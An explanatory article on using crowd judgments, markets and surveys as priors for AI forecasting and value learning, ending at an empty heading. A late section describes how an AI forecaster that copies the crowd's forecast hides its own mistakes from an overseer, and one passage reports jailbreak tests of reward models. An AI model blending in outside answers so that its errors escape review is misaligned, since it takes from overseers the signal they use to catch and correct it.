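An AI forecaster that copies a 5-cent price when the true chance is 3.4% adds less than 0.0003 to its expected Brier score. But its odds are about 1.5 times the true odds, which matters to someone deciding how much to pay for insurance against a rare disaster.

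On Polymarket, the result depends on how researchers take the average. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses records of 588 million trades. Polymarket groups related contracts into events, so a presidential election is one event with a contract for each candidate. The table covers purchases below 10 cents. A positive number in the last column means the contracts paid off more often than their prices implied.

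| Method of averaging | Return | Payoff rate minus price (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.24 |
| Each event counts equally | +4.1% | +0.20 |
| All purchases pooled | −19.3% | −0.23 |

The return in the bottom row is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −47% to +8%. In the top row, buyers lost money on average even though the contracts paid off slightly more often than their prices implied. This can happen because a small error is a large fraction of a tiny price. Suppose a 1-cent contract pays off 0.5% of the time and an 8-cent contract 9% of the time. The returns are −50% and +12.5%, an average loss of about 19%, but on average the contracts pay off 0.25 percentage points more often than their prices imply. For a prior, the relevant measure is the error in probability, which is small here however it is averaged.

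The bias also varies by subject. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found it in politics and crypto whether they counted contracts equally or pooled all purchases, but not in sports. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) notes that earlier studies found the reverse bias in some betting on baseball and ice hockey. In *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) studied contracts on the day's highest temperature. Long shots were overpriced mainly well before the outcome, while in the last 12 hours favourites were overpriced, by nearly ten times as much. A developer who raised all high prices to correct for the classic bias would make those late forecasts worse.

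### Stereotypes in common-sense databases

People who write down common knowledge, unlike traders, usually don't lose money when they are wrong. ConceptNet is a database of everyday facts that grew out of a project collecting statements from online volunteers. GenericsKB gathers general statements from public websites. Both include prejudices that contributors recorded as facts. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) searched both collections for statements using any of 329 words for nationalities, religions, professions and genders. One ConceptNet entry linked "lawyer" to "dishonest".

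The researchers used two automatic classifiers, one for the tone of a statement and one for how favourably it presents a group. Depending on the classifier, 3% to 5% of ConceptNet statements and 37% to 39% of GenericsKB statements were classified as positive or negative rather than neutral. These figures are rough, because paid workers who checked a sample agreed with only about half of the first classifier's findings of prejudice and about a third of the second's.

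Mehrabi and colleagues tested whether ConceptNet's biases carried over to COMeT, an early GPT model trained further on ConceptNet to generate new common-sense statements. One statement it generated was that Mexicans cause poverty. About 37% of its statements about these groups were positive or negative in tone, compared with 4.5% in ConceptNet. The comparison is loose because the researchers asked COMeT to complete every type of statement for every group, including what the group causes. A story generator trained partly on ConceptNet also wrote negative sentences about some religions up to 60% of the time.

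They then removed every ConceptNet statement that either classifier had flagged and retrained COMeT. Human raters judged 60.5% of the new model's statements neutral, up from 55.8%, but the validity score they gave the statements fell from 55.8 to 49.9. The small improvement suggests that many of the stereotypes came from the large amount of other text GPT had already learned from, or from prejudiced statements the classifiers missed. The filter also removed favourable statements, including any that were true, which may help explain the lower validity score.

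More recent audits have examined the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studies preference models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. It traces some of their biases to features that differ between the answers people chose and those they rejected. Its remedy is to add comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature is rejected.

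### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people making these comparisons also prefer typical text, partly because familiar wording is easy to read and therefore seems truer and better. They call this *typicality bias* and blame it for *mode collapse*, in which a language model gives nearly the same answer every time even when many answers would be acceptable.

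They measured typicality by the probability p(y) that a base model, one not yet trained on human preferences, gives to an answer y. They then assumed:

rating(y) = quality(y) + t × log p(y)

A positive t means that raters favour typical text over equally good alternatives. The researchers estimated t from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of t was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since two correct answers can differ in clarity.

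Training can turn a mild preference into a strong one. If a developer trains a model to earn high ratings, with a penalty λ for moving away from the base model, the ideal result is:

probability of y ∝ p(y)^(1 + t/λ) × exp(quality(y)/λ)

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If t equals λ, the exponent is 2 and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. If t is five times λ, the most common joke's share rises to over 98%. An exponent above 1 has the opposite effect to a power prior, which uses an exponent below 1 to weaken its source's influence.

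*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) illustrates mode collapse with 1.1 million poems from 16 models. The same stock words, opening phrases and rhymes kept recurring, although the less common poems were still diverse. Users can recover some of the lost variety. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues asked for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke, which raised a diversity score from 30 to 62.5 out of 100. Asking for five jokes without probabilities gave 58.8, so most of the gain came from requesting a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little or no advantage in requesting probabilities.

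Typicality bias is probably only one cause of mode collapse. According to research cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), models keep their variety when they learn from example answers and lose it when they learn from preferences. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account, but it would also fit a fault in the training method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) produced mode collapse without human ratings, in small models trained on an artificial language. The cause was error in estimating the language's probabilities from limited data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the problem to the way these models pick a single answer, which it traces to their training to follow instructions.

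### Recalibrating and reweighting people

Recalibration can remove a consistent error if enough outcomes are known. It corrected the blood-cell labels, but only after pooling, and it could correct the low prices on Kalshi. It is less useful when the bias keeps changing. Qiu and Qiu found that simple recalibration of temperature markets brought no statistically significant improvement.

A developer could correct for typicality bias similarly, by estimating t and subtracting t × log p(y) from the ratings. Estimating t requires separate ratings of quality as the known outcomes. A claim like "lawyers are dishonest" has no clear outcome to fit a curve to.

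Weighting people by their track record helps if some are less biased than others. If everyone's estimate is five points too high, any weighted average of those estimates is also five points too high. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket traders lost money on long shots at every level of experience, so weighting traders by experience would probably not remove the market's favourite–longshot bias.

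If people have different amounts of the same bias, giving some of them negative weights can cancel it. Suppose one forecaster is typically two points too high and another is typically four points too high. Doubling the first forecast and subtracting the second removes the bias, though it magnifies their random errors. An analyst can find such weights only from past outcomes, as Douven did for language models.

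Dawid and Skene's method estimates people's accuracy from how well they agree, so it needs no outcomes but can go wrong when most people make the same mistake. If six of ten labellers mistake a blast for a normal cell, the method may classify the cell as normal and lower its accuracy estimates for the four who were right.

### Recruiting for diversity

A varied crowd can cancel out a bias, even when the true outcomes are unknown, if its members err in opposite directions. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) tested a related idea in two experiments, one with 947 people predicting inflation and one with 1,198 people in an estimation game. Crowds were more accurate when members chose their own decision aids than when they were randomly assigned the same aids. The advantage came from people using different aids, which led them to make different errors, and not from people converging on the most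 accurate aids.

Recruiting a diverse crowd helps less when the situation causes the bias. If few of the images contain blasts, labellers from ten countries are all likely to miss some. Recruiting members of a stereotyped group may bring in people who disagree with the stereotype, but a small group can still be outvoted. Without some way to check the answers, an analyst also can't tell whether a diverse crowd's biases have cancelled out.

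### The "surprisingly popular" answer

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can overturn a majority without needing any record of past outcomes. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The analyst chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose a crowd is asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 60% believe it is and answer "yes". They expect 85% of the crowd to agree with them. The other 40% know the answer is "no", but they also know the mistake is common and expect 60% of the crowd to make it. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 60%, or 75%. Only 60% said "yes", so "no" is surprisingly popular, with 40% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%. The rule picks "no", which is correct.

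The theory assumes that people know roughly how a crowd would vote in each case. Here, 90% would say "yes" if Sydney were the capital, and 60% would say so if it weren't. Someone who is unsure predicts a figure in between, so the average prediction is above 60% unless everyone already knows the answer. A "yes" vote of 60% is therefore lower than predicted, which suggests that the answer is "no".

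The rule could help against intuitive errors if some people recognise them and expect others to make them. It is less promising for the prevalence effect, because a labeller who spots a blast has little reason to think others will miss it. Suppose 40% of labellers spot it and expect 90% to say "blast", while the other 60% expect only 10% to. The average prediction for "blast" is then 42%, slightly more than the 40% who said it, so the rule selects the majority's answer, which is wrong.

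The rule can't correct market prices by itself either, since prices don't include traders' predictions about each other. For stereotypes, a surprisingly unpopular prejudice may only show that people overestimate how prejudiced others are. The rule also can't restore variety when several jokes are equally good, because it is designed to find a single right answer. Even where there is a right answer, a developer needs some known outcomes to check how often the rule finds it.

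## Surveys of preferences and moral judgments: priors for value learning

Developers can't check a crowd's moral judgments against known outcomes. If 60% of new restaurants close, a crowd that predicted 30% was wrong. But nothing that happens after a crash can show whether a crowd was right that a self-driving car should save a doctor before an athlete. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) draw the same contrast in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, using a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, and a scale could confirm it, but they argue that moral questions can't be checked this way.

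*Value learning* means inferring what people want or approve of from their judgments and behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. If the system misjudges what people value, more answers from them will reveal the mistake. Evidence can also correct the factual beliefs behind a moral view. Someone who opposes a needle exchange because she expects it to increase drug use may change her mind if drug use falls. But she can't learn from any statistic how much a drug user's health should count against a neighbour's peace of mind, so data leave that part of her prior unchanged.

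### From a group's values to one person's

The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Visitors choose whether the car stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. The groups are drawn from twenty kinds of character, including girls, pregnant women, doctors and dogs, who may be passengers or pedestrians crossing on a red or green light. By October 2017, more than 3 million people from over 180 countries had given over 30 million answers.

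Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used these answers to infer people's moral principles. Their model assumes that each person weights each of 18 features, such as being young or being a doctor, and adds up the weights for each outcome. It converts the difference between the two totals into the probability of choosing one outcome over the other, using the formula that RENEW applied to comparisons of realism.

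A visitor sees 13 dilemmas in a session, which is too few to estimate 18 weights. The model therefore assumes that her weights come from a distribution shared by her group, which might be her country:

w(person) ~ Normal(w(group), Σ)

Here w(group) contains the group's average weights. Σ describes how much members differ on each weight and which weights tend to go together, as concern for infants and for pregnant women probably do. The model estimates w(group) and Σ from everyone's answers, and together they give the prior for each new member. Statisticians call this a *hierarchical* model.

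A simplified case with one weight shows how the prior works. Suppose the group's average weight for youth is 1, so a typical member would save a child over an adult 73% of the time if nothing else differed. A new respondent's own answers suggest a weight of −0.5, or 38%. If the uncertainty in her answers is roughly normal, the model estimates her weight as:

estimate = k × (her answers) + (1 − k) × (group average), where k = s²/(s² + v)

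The variance among members of the group is s², and v is the variance of the estimate from her answers alone. The table uses s² = 0.25 for a group whose members are alike and s² = 1 for one whose members differ. It uses v = 1 after eight answers and v = 0.1 after eighty.

| Case | Weight on her own answers | Estimate | Predicted chance that she saves the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight answers, members alike | 20% | 0.70 | 67% |
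| Eight answers, members differ | 50% | 0.25 | 56% |
| Eighty answers, members alike | 71% | −0.07 | 48% |

To test the full model, Kim and colleagues trained it on each person's first eight judgments and used it to predict their next five. Predictions improved as the number of people in the training data increased from 4 to 128, although each person still supplied only eight answers. A version that treated everyone separately did not improve, because it could learn nothing about one person from another's answers. Americans in one sample also took longer over dilemmas where the model gave each choice a probability near 50%, which suggests that it had learned which choices people find hard.

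In this model, the survey is a prior in the strict sense, and a respondent can override it by answering more questions. Her answers correct the model's estimate of what she values, which is a fact about her. The model is least accurate for people who differ from their group and have answered few questions, because the prior moves its estimates furthest from their actual views.

### A voting rule learned from 1.3 million people

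A system that can predict each person's choice still needs a way to decide what the car should do when people disagree. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system to make that decision from 18.3 million Moral Machine answers. They estimated a list of weights for each of 1.3 million voters, averaged the lists into one, and had the system choose the option that scored highest under the averaged weights. They averaged in advance because a car about to crash can't run a separate model for each voter. They intended the system only for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and the law doesn't resolve.

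Different voting rules often pick different winners. Under plurality rule, the option with the most first places wins. In a *Borda count*, an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in their averaged model, the highest-scoring option wins under both rules and many others. The proof relies on the averaged model giving every option the same amount of random variation around its score. The choice of rule matters most when voters split into camps, as real voters may, but the averaged model doesn't represent camps.

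Averaging weights can also give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose two voters give a feature a weight of 0.5 and a third gives it −2, which is larger in magnitude because she answered more consistently. The average is −0.33, so the system uses a negative weight even though two of the three voters gave a positive one.

On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the separate voter models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore lost little, but the test didn't measure whether real voters accepted the results. The separate models were also rough. Moral Machine visitors averaged about 14 comparisons each, and in a simulation even 30 per voter produced the right winner only 84.3% of the time, while 100 produced it 92.4% of the time. A later project with a Pittsburgh food charity involved a few dozen donors,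 recipients, volunteers and staff. Many made up to 100 comparisons, and their models predicted about 90% of their choices.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises using the survey's results to make decisions. One of the survey's creators had called its purpose purely descriptive, yet several of the creators then proposed using the results to automate choices. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves question whether gender and profession should help decide who lives. The dilemmas also leave out how likely and how severe each injury would be, which would have to factor into a real car's decisions.

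### When the pooled score picks an option that most people reject

Developers train chatbots on comparisons too, usually by fitting one score per answer to the choices of many raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study choices that depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that influences the raters but isn't given to the model, such as their income or the instructions they followed. They prove that with enough data, and with all pairs compared equally often, the scores rank answers by a version of the Borda count. An answer's count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

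Suppose a user asks a chatbot what is wrong with her novel, and it can answer bluntly, answer gently or refuse. Sixty percent of raters rank these responses, from best to worst, as blunt, gentle, refusal. The other 40% find bluntness cruel and rank them gentle, refusal, blunt.

| Answer | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to gentle | Preferred to refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
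| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The gentle answer gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the blunt one. This may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks the gentle answer last. But the result depends on including the refusal, which is nobody's first choice. Without it, the blunt answer would win by 60% to 40%.

The majority could also get the blunt answer chosen by lying. If its members claimed to prefer a refusal to the gentle answer, the gentle answer's count would fall to 40%, the refusal's would rise to 50%, and the blunt answer would win with 60%. Voting theorists have long known that a Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting.

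Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and lose one unit of benefit by reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grants would benefit users by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving them out, so the chatbot learns not to mention them.

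Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a mild preference and a strong one produce the same answer. Comparisons do rank options correctly by average benefit if hidden context adds the same pattern of random variation to every option. Giving intense preferences their full weight is also risky, because fanatics' preferences would then count heavily.

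### Keeping the range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of scores instead of one, with a wider range when raters disagree more. A developer can then make the chatbot cautious by judging each answer by the 1st percentile of its range. If one answer averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 2, the second has the higher average. But the first scores about 0.5 at the 1st percentile and the second about −3.2, so a cautious chatbot would prefer the first.

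They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons reward the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. The method detected the conflict without data on which instruction applied. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

The researchers then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary scoring model rated the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the best cautious model. Without the caution, that same model did so 32.1% of the time, so recording the disagreement helped only when the developer also decided how to use it. The cautious model predicted which answers raters found more helpful with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for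 the ordinary model.

The split in this test came from two sets of instructions, which is simpler than a moral dispute. In a moral dispute, judging answers by their worst scores would give a near-veto to whoever objects most. A wide range of scores also doesn't show whether people have different values or some of them made mistakes.

### Behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how hard it is to tell a person's values from her errors when an observer sees only her behaviour. They describe that behaviour as the result of a reward, which is what she values, and a planner, which is how she turns those values into actions, including all her errors.

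Take a man who buys a lottery ticket every Friday. At least four explanations fit equally well.

| What he values | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Money | Sensibly, except that he overrates small chances |
| Buying a ticket on Fridays | Perfectly |
| Nothing | He buys tickets whatever his values are |
| Being poorer | He pursues the opposite of what he values, and overrates small chances |

Watching him longer won't show which explanation is right, because each can be made to fit everything he would do in every possible situation. An AI system that acted on the last explanation would try to ruin him.

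Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. The fourth explanation is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the signs of the reward and the planner. The second and third are among the simplest, because they need little more than a description of what he does. These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly.

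The explanation we would endorse is probably more complicated because it has to record the size of every bias, though they argue for this without proving it. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's errors would need thousands of such details.

In Bayesian terms, the probability of someone's behaviour given her values is an average over all possible planners, so an analyst can't calculate it without a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary beliefs about people's errors and rewards "normative assumptions". They link the result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't by themselves establish what ought to be.

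People often agree that a friend has acted against her own interests, so they must share beliefs about human error that go beyond what they have observed. A developer could collect and pool those beliefs. But people from India and the United States explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects what people say they value.

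Surveys have the same problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. Kim and colleagues assume that people's errors are random, so their model treats consistent mistakes as part of people's principles. If visitors tend to overlook the traffic light in the picture, the model will infer that they care little about jaywalking. In the same way, a model can treat raters' taste for familiar wording as a value.

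### Borrowing a model of human error

Psychologists have studied human error for decades, and their models could supply some of the missing assumptions. Most people turn down a coin toss to win or lose $100, although on average they would lose nothing by taking it. One model, BEAST, explains choices between gambles by combining each gamble's expected value with four tendencies. People sometimes expect the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, pay attention mainly to whether they will win or lose, or try to avoid immediate regret.

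Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, turned BEAST into a prior for a neural network. They had BEAST predict people's choices in about 100,000 invented problems and trained a network to copy those predictions. They then trained it further on a small number of real choices, which could correct errors in the psychologists' theory.

In a 2015 competition to predict what share of people would choose each gamble, standard machine learning methods that were given only the gambles had mean squared errors of 0.055 or more. The error was 0.0099 for BEAST, 0.0070 for the best earlier combination of BEAST and machine learning, and 0.0053 for the pretrained network.

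The researchers then collected 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems. With 1% of the training data, the pretrained network had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for a network that started from random weights. With all the data, the errors were almost equal, at 0.00945 and 0.00947.

This experiment measures how well a model predicts choices, so it can't distinguish the four explanations of the lottery tickets, which all predict the same choices. A value learner also has to identify which influences on a choice are mistakes. BEAST keeps expected value separate from the four tendencies, so a developer can treat expecting the worst as an error and correct for it, though someone else might call it a reasonable wish for security. Once a network has learned BEAST's predictions, even that separation is hard to see in its weights.

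*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) applies the same combination of psychology and machine learning to ethics. It presents a model of Moral Machine choices that predicts what people do when principles conflict and is simple enough to explain why. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) continues this work on moral decisions. A developer can learn from such an explanation that people favour the young, but she still has to decide whether to treat this preference as a value or a bias.

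### Delphi, trained on 1.7 million verdicts

Researchers can also ask people directly what is right and wrong. The Allen Institute for AI did this to train Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of everyday situations. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white crowd workers in the United States. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

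The institute put Delphi online in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts from it, and that the institute added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children favorably but labeled spending $15 billion wasteful.

Talat and colleagues say that correcting such answers would not solve the main problem, because a model that copied the crowd well would still only reproduce the opinions of one population at one time, and many of those opinions may be prejudices. Their example is hostility towards Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. They also point out that the training data mix moral judgments with other kinds of judgment. For example, Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is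 unwise but hardly immoral.

Delphi's creators described it as a model of the moral views people actually hold. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that outputs "it's wrong" gives the user a norm to follow, whatever its creators intended. Nobody is clearly responsible for the verdict, since the crowd workers never saw the case and have no control over the model.

Delphi's creators, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, gave a fuller account in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), reporting that Delphi matched crowd workers' labels on 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, and Delphi had the advantage of training on other examples from the same collection. Because the figure measures agreement with the crowd, Delphi would also score higher by copying the crowd's prejudices.

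Jiang and colleagues therefore checked Delphi against a standard from outside the crowd, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 social groups to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. The rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or social class, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. Changing "have" to "should have" lowered the overall rate to 0.2%. Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as claims about how the world is, confusing beliefs with values.

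The declaration is also a product of human agreement, so comparing judgments with it doesn't test them against an independent measure, as weighing the ox tested the crowd's guesses. The comparison can show where everyday judgments conflict with principles that many people endorse, and a developer can then decide which to change. Jiang and colleagues take this approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that moral principles could be found by studying many people's verdicts on many cases. He later argued that principles should also be able to correct the verdicts.

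Delphi's developers collected new crowd judgments on subjects where the public version had failed, which cut the rejection rate from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also combined Delphi with written rules such as "do not kill". The combined system breaks a case like "genocide if it creates jobs" into parts, gathers verdicts on the parts from Delphi and the rules, and looks for the set of verdicts with the fewest contradictions. Because the developers choose the rules, part of the prior now comes from them instead of the crowd.

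### Constitutions from the public

The public can also help choose the rules. In *Constitutional AI*, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and train a language model on its own assessments of how well its answers follow them. People can read and dispute a constitution, unlike the weights of a scoring model.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) had a broadly representative group of US adults supply the principles for an AI model. According to *C3AI* (2025), members of the public proposed and voted on guidelines for AI behaviour, and the researchers selected some based on the votes. The researchers then grouped and rewrote these by hand, which gave their own judgment some influence, and trained a model on the resulting public constitution of 75 clauses.

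According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the model trained on the public constitution performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own. This is encouraging evidence that public input need not make a model worse. It doesn't show that each principle had an effect because, according to *C3AI*, nobody had yet tested how closely such a model follows any particular principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also warns that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose would govern everyone.

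*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses sortition, which means choosing people by lottery as courts do with juries, to bring an existing pool of raters closer to the make-up of the US adult population before training chatbots on their preferences. Language models then rank the chatbots' answers by how well they fit the 75 public clauses. Different people supplied the clauses, so the test doesn't simply reward agreement with the raters. But the raters and the clauses are both meant to represent US adults, so the test would miss an error that most US adults share.

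Even when a representative sample settles whose judgments count, there is still the question of how to combine them. If 45% of the public rejects a principle, a constitution can include it as if everyone agreed, omit it, or state that people are divided. Only the last option preserves information about the disagreement, as soft labels do for blurred photographs. People's reasons could add more information, because two people may reject a principle for reasons that call for different changes. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) addresses how to learn principles grounded in such reasons and values.

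### How long a majority's answer should last

Supporters of pooling point out that the alternative is usually a small group of developers deciding for everyone. Philosophers have not agreed on a set of principles that could replace public opinion, and an AI system sometimes has to act anyway. Pooling can also cancel out one person's odd moral mistakes. Jiang and colleagues cite research suggesting that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups, although their model, Delphi, labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, when many people there find it offensive.

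Critics worry most about the mistakes that nearly everyone makes. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's 1871 observation that a belief held by a whole age can look absurd to the next. People stopped defending slavery partly because a minority kept arguing against it. A model trained on the judgments of 1800 would have consistently rated slavery acceptable, and its users couldn't have changed that by arguing with it. Talat and colleagues call a system of this kind "populism without democracy", because it relies on majority opinion without letting anyone debate the result.

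A widely used model could also affect the next survey. If millions of people ask it what is right, some will adopt its answers, and a developer who then polls them will find more support for those answers than before. No single event would correct a shared moral error the way one collision would have corrected the game players who wrongly avoided green squares.

Developers therefore have to make corrections possible themselves. They can repeat surveys, publish the principles and let people appeal decisions. They can also limit what the pooled judgment decides. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest adding legal and ethical principles over time and using the public's choice only where those principles don't settle the decision.

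A project on kidney donation tightly limited the influence of pooled judgments. Its researchers asked 289 crowd workers to choose between simplified types of patient and turned the answers into priorities. The matching program first finds every plan that gives kidneys to the largest possible number of patients, then uses the priorities only to choose among those plans. A prejudice among the workers could not reduce the number of people who get a kidney, but it could still determine which people get one.

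## Live tournaments and consistency tests: checking AI forecasters

Unlike a moral judgment, a forecast can eventually be scored against the outcome. Someone who has to act on an AI system's forecast can't wait for that, so the obvious check is to compare it with a crowd forecast. This works well while the crowd is more accurate. In 2026 the best AI forecasters became about as accurate as the best human ones, so a disagreement between them no longer shows which is wrong.

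### How close the contest is

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that superforecasters still led on ForecastBench's market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. According to Dominus, an AI system first passed the superforecasters on 29 June.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* followed in July. It compares AI systems with the superforecasters' median forecast on market and dataset questions combined. The superforecasters narrowly beat Cassi, the best AI system. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a lead that large 41% of the time. The figure was 14% to 16% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A test like this can fail to find a difference because there is none or because there is too little data. The Institute, which runs the benchmark,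 claims only that parity is likely.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, argues that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although randomised trials have found that teams forecast better than individuals. Some "market questions" were also easy to answer from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

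The age of the human scores is the most serious of these problems. Dominus counts 39 superforecasters, who forecast on one day, and only 57 of their market questions had outcomes by August 2026. No AI system in the current comparison answered the same questions, so the benchmark measures both groups by how far they beat the market. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by the same margin takes more skill now, so the comparison understates the AI systems' skill relative to the superforecasters'. It overstates that skill if markets have become less accurate. The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results from it by early December.

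Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Ten professional forecasters compete with the ten best bots, and each team's answer to a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared ones can't get a bot onto the team. To calculate the score, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A negative score means the professionals did better.

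| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | roughly −7 to 6 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the professionals' lead as 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. The last interval in the table, calculated from those two numbers, is wide enough that either team could be several points better. The result is therefore weak evidence that the teams are exactly equal, but good evidence that the 2025 gap has mostly closed.

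The results favor people more when forecasters are compared individually. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the spring the professional team also did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won.

All of these questions have answers within months, and neither people nor AI systems score close to perfect. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives overall Brier Index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people, out of a possible 100.

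### Why a crowd forecast can't be both input and check

A crowd that is no better than the AI forecaster can still reveal the AI's mistakes, because the two may be wrong on different questions. It can't do this if the AI is given the crowd's forecast before making its own.

Suppose an AI forecaster misreads a question about a rail strike and would answer 70%, while the crowd's forecast is 20%. An overseer who compares them sees a 50-point gap and investigates. If the system instead blends the two forecasts, giving the crowd's 80% of the weight, it answers 30%. The gap shrinks to 10 points, and the overseer probably lets it pass. The blend is a better forecast than 70%, but the system still misreads the question, and the same error may affect the next question, which might have no crowd forecast to offset it.

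The same point follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an AI forecaster makes a serious mistake on 10% of questions. Working alone, it lands within ten points of the crowd on 80% of the questions where it makes no serious mistake and on 20% of those where it does. The probability of a serious mistake then falls from 10% to about 3% if its answer is close to the crowd's, and rises to about 31% if it isn't. If the system copies the crowd, the two always agree, whether or not it would have made a mistake alone, so the probability stays at 10%.

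Some AI forecasters stay very close to market prices. Good Judgment cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its prompts. Dominus found correlations above 0.95 in 77 of 531 sets of forecasts. He warns that a high correlation doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster would often agree with a good market.

The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right". So on these questions, an AI system's agreement with the superforecasters also comes partly from the shared price, and the two forecasts are not independent.

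### Withholding the crowd forecast

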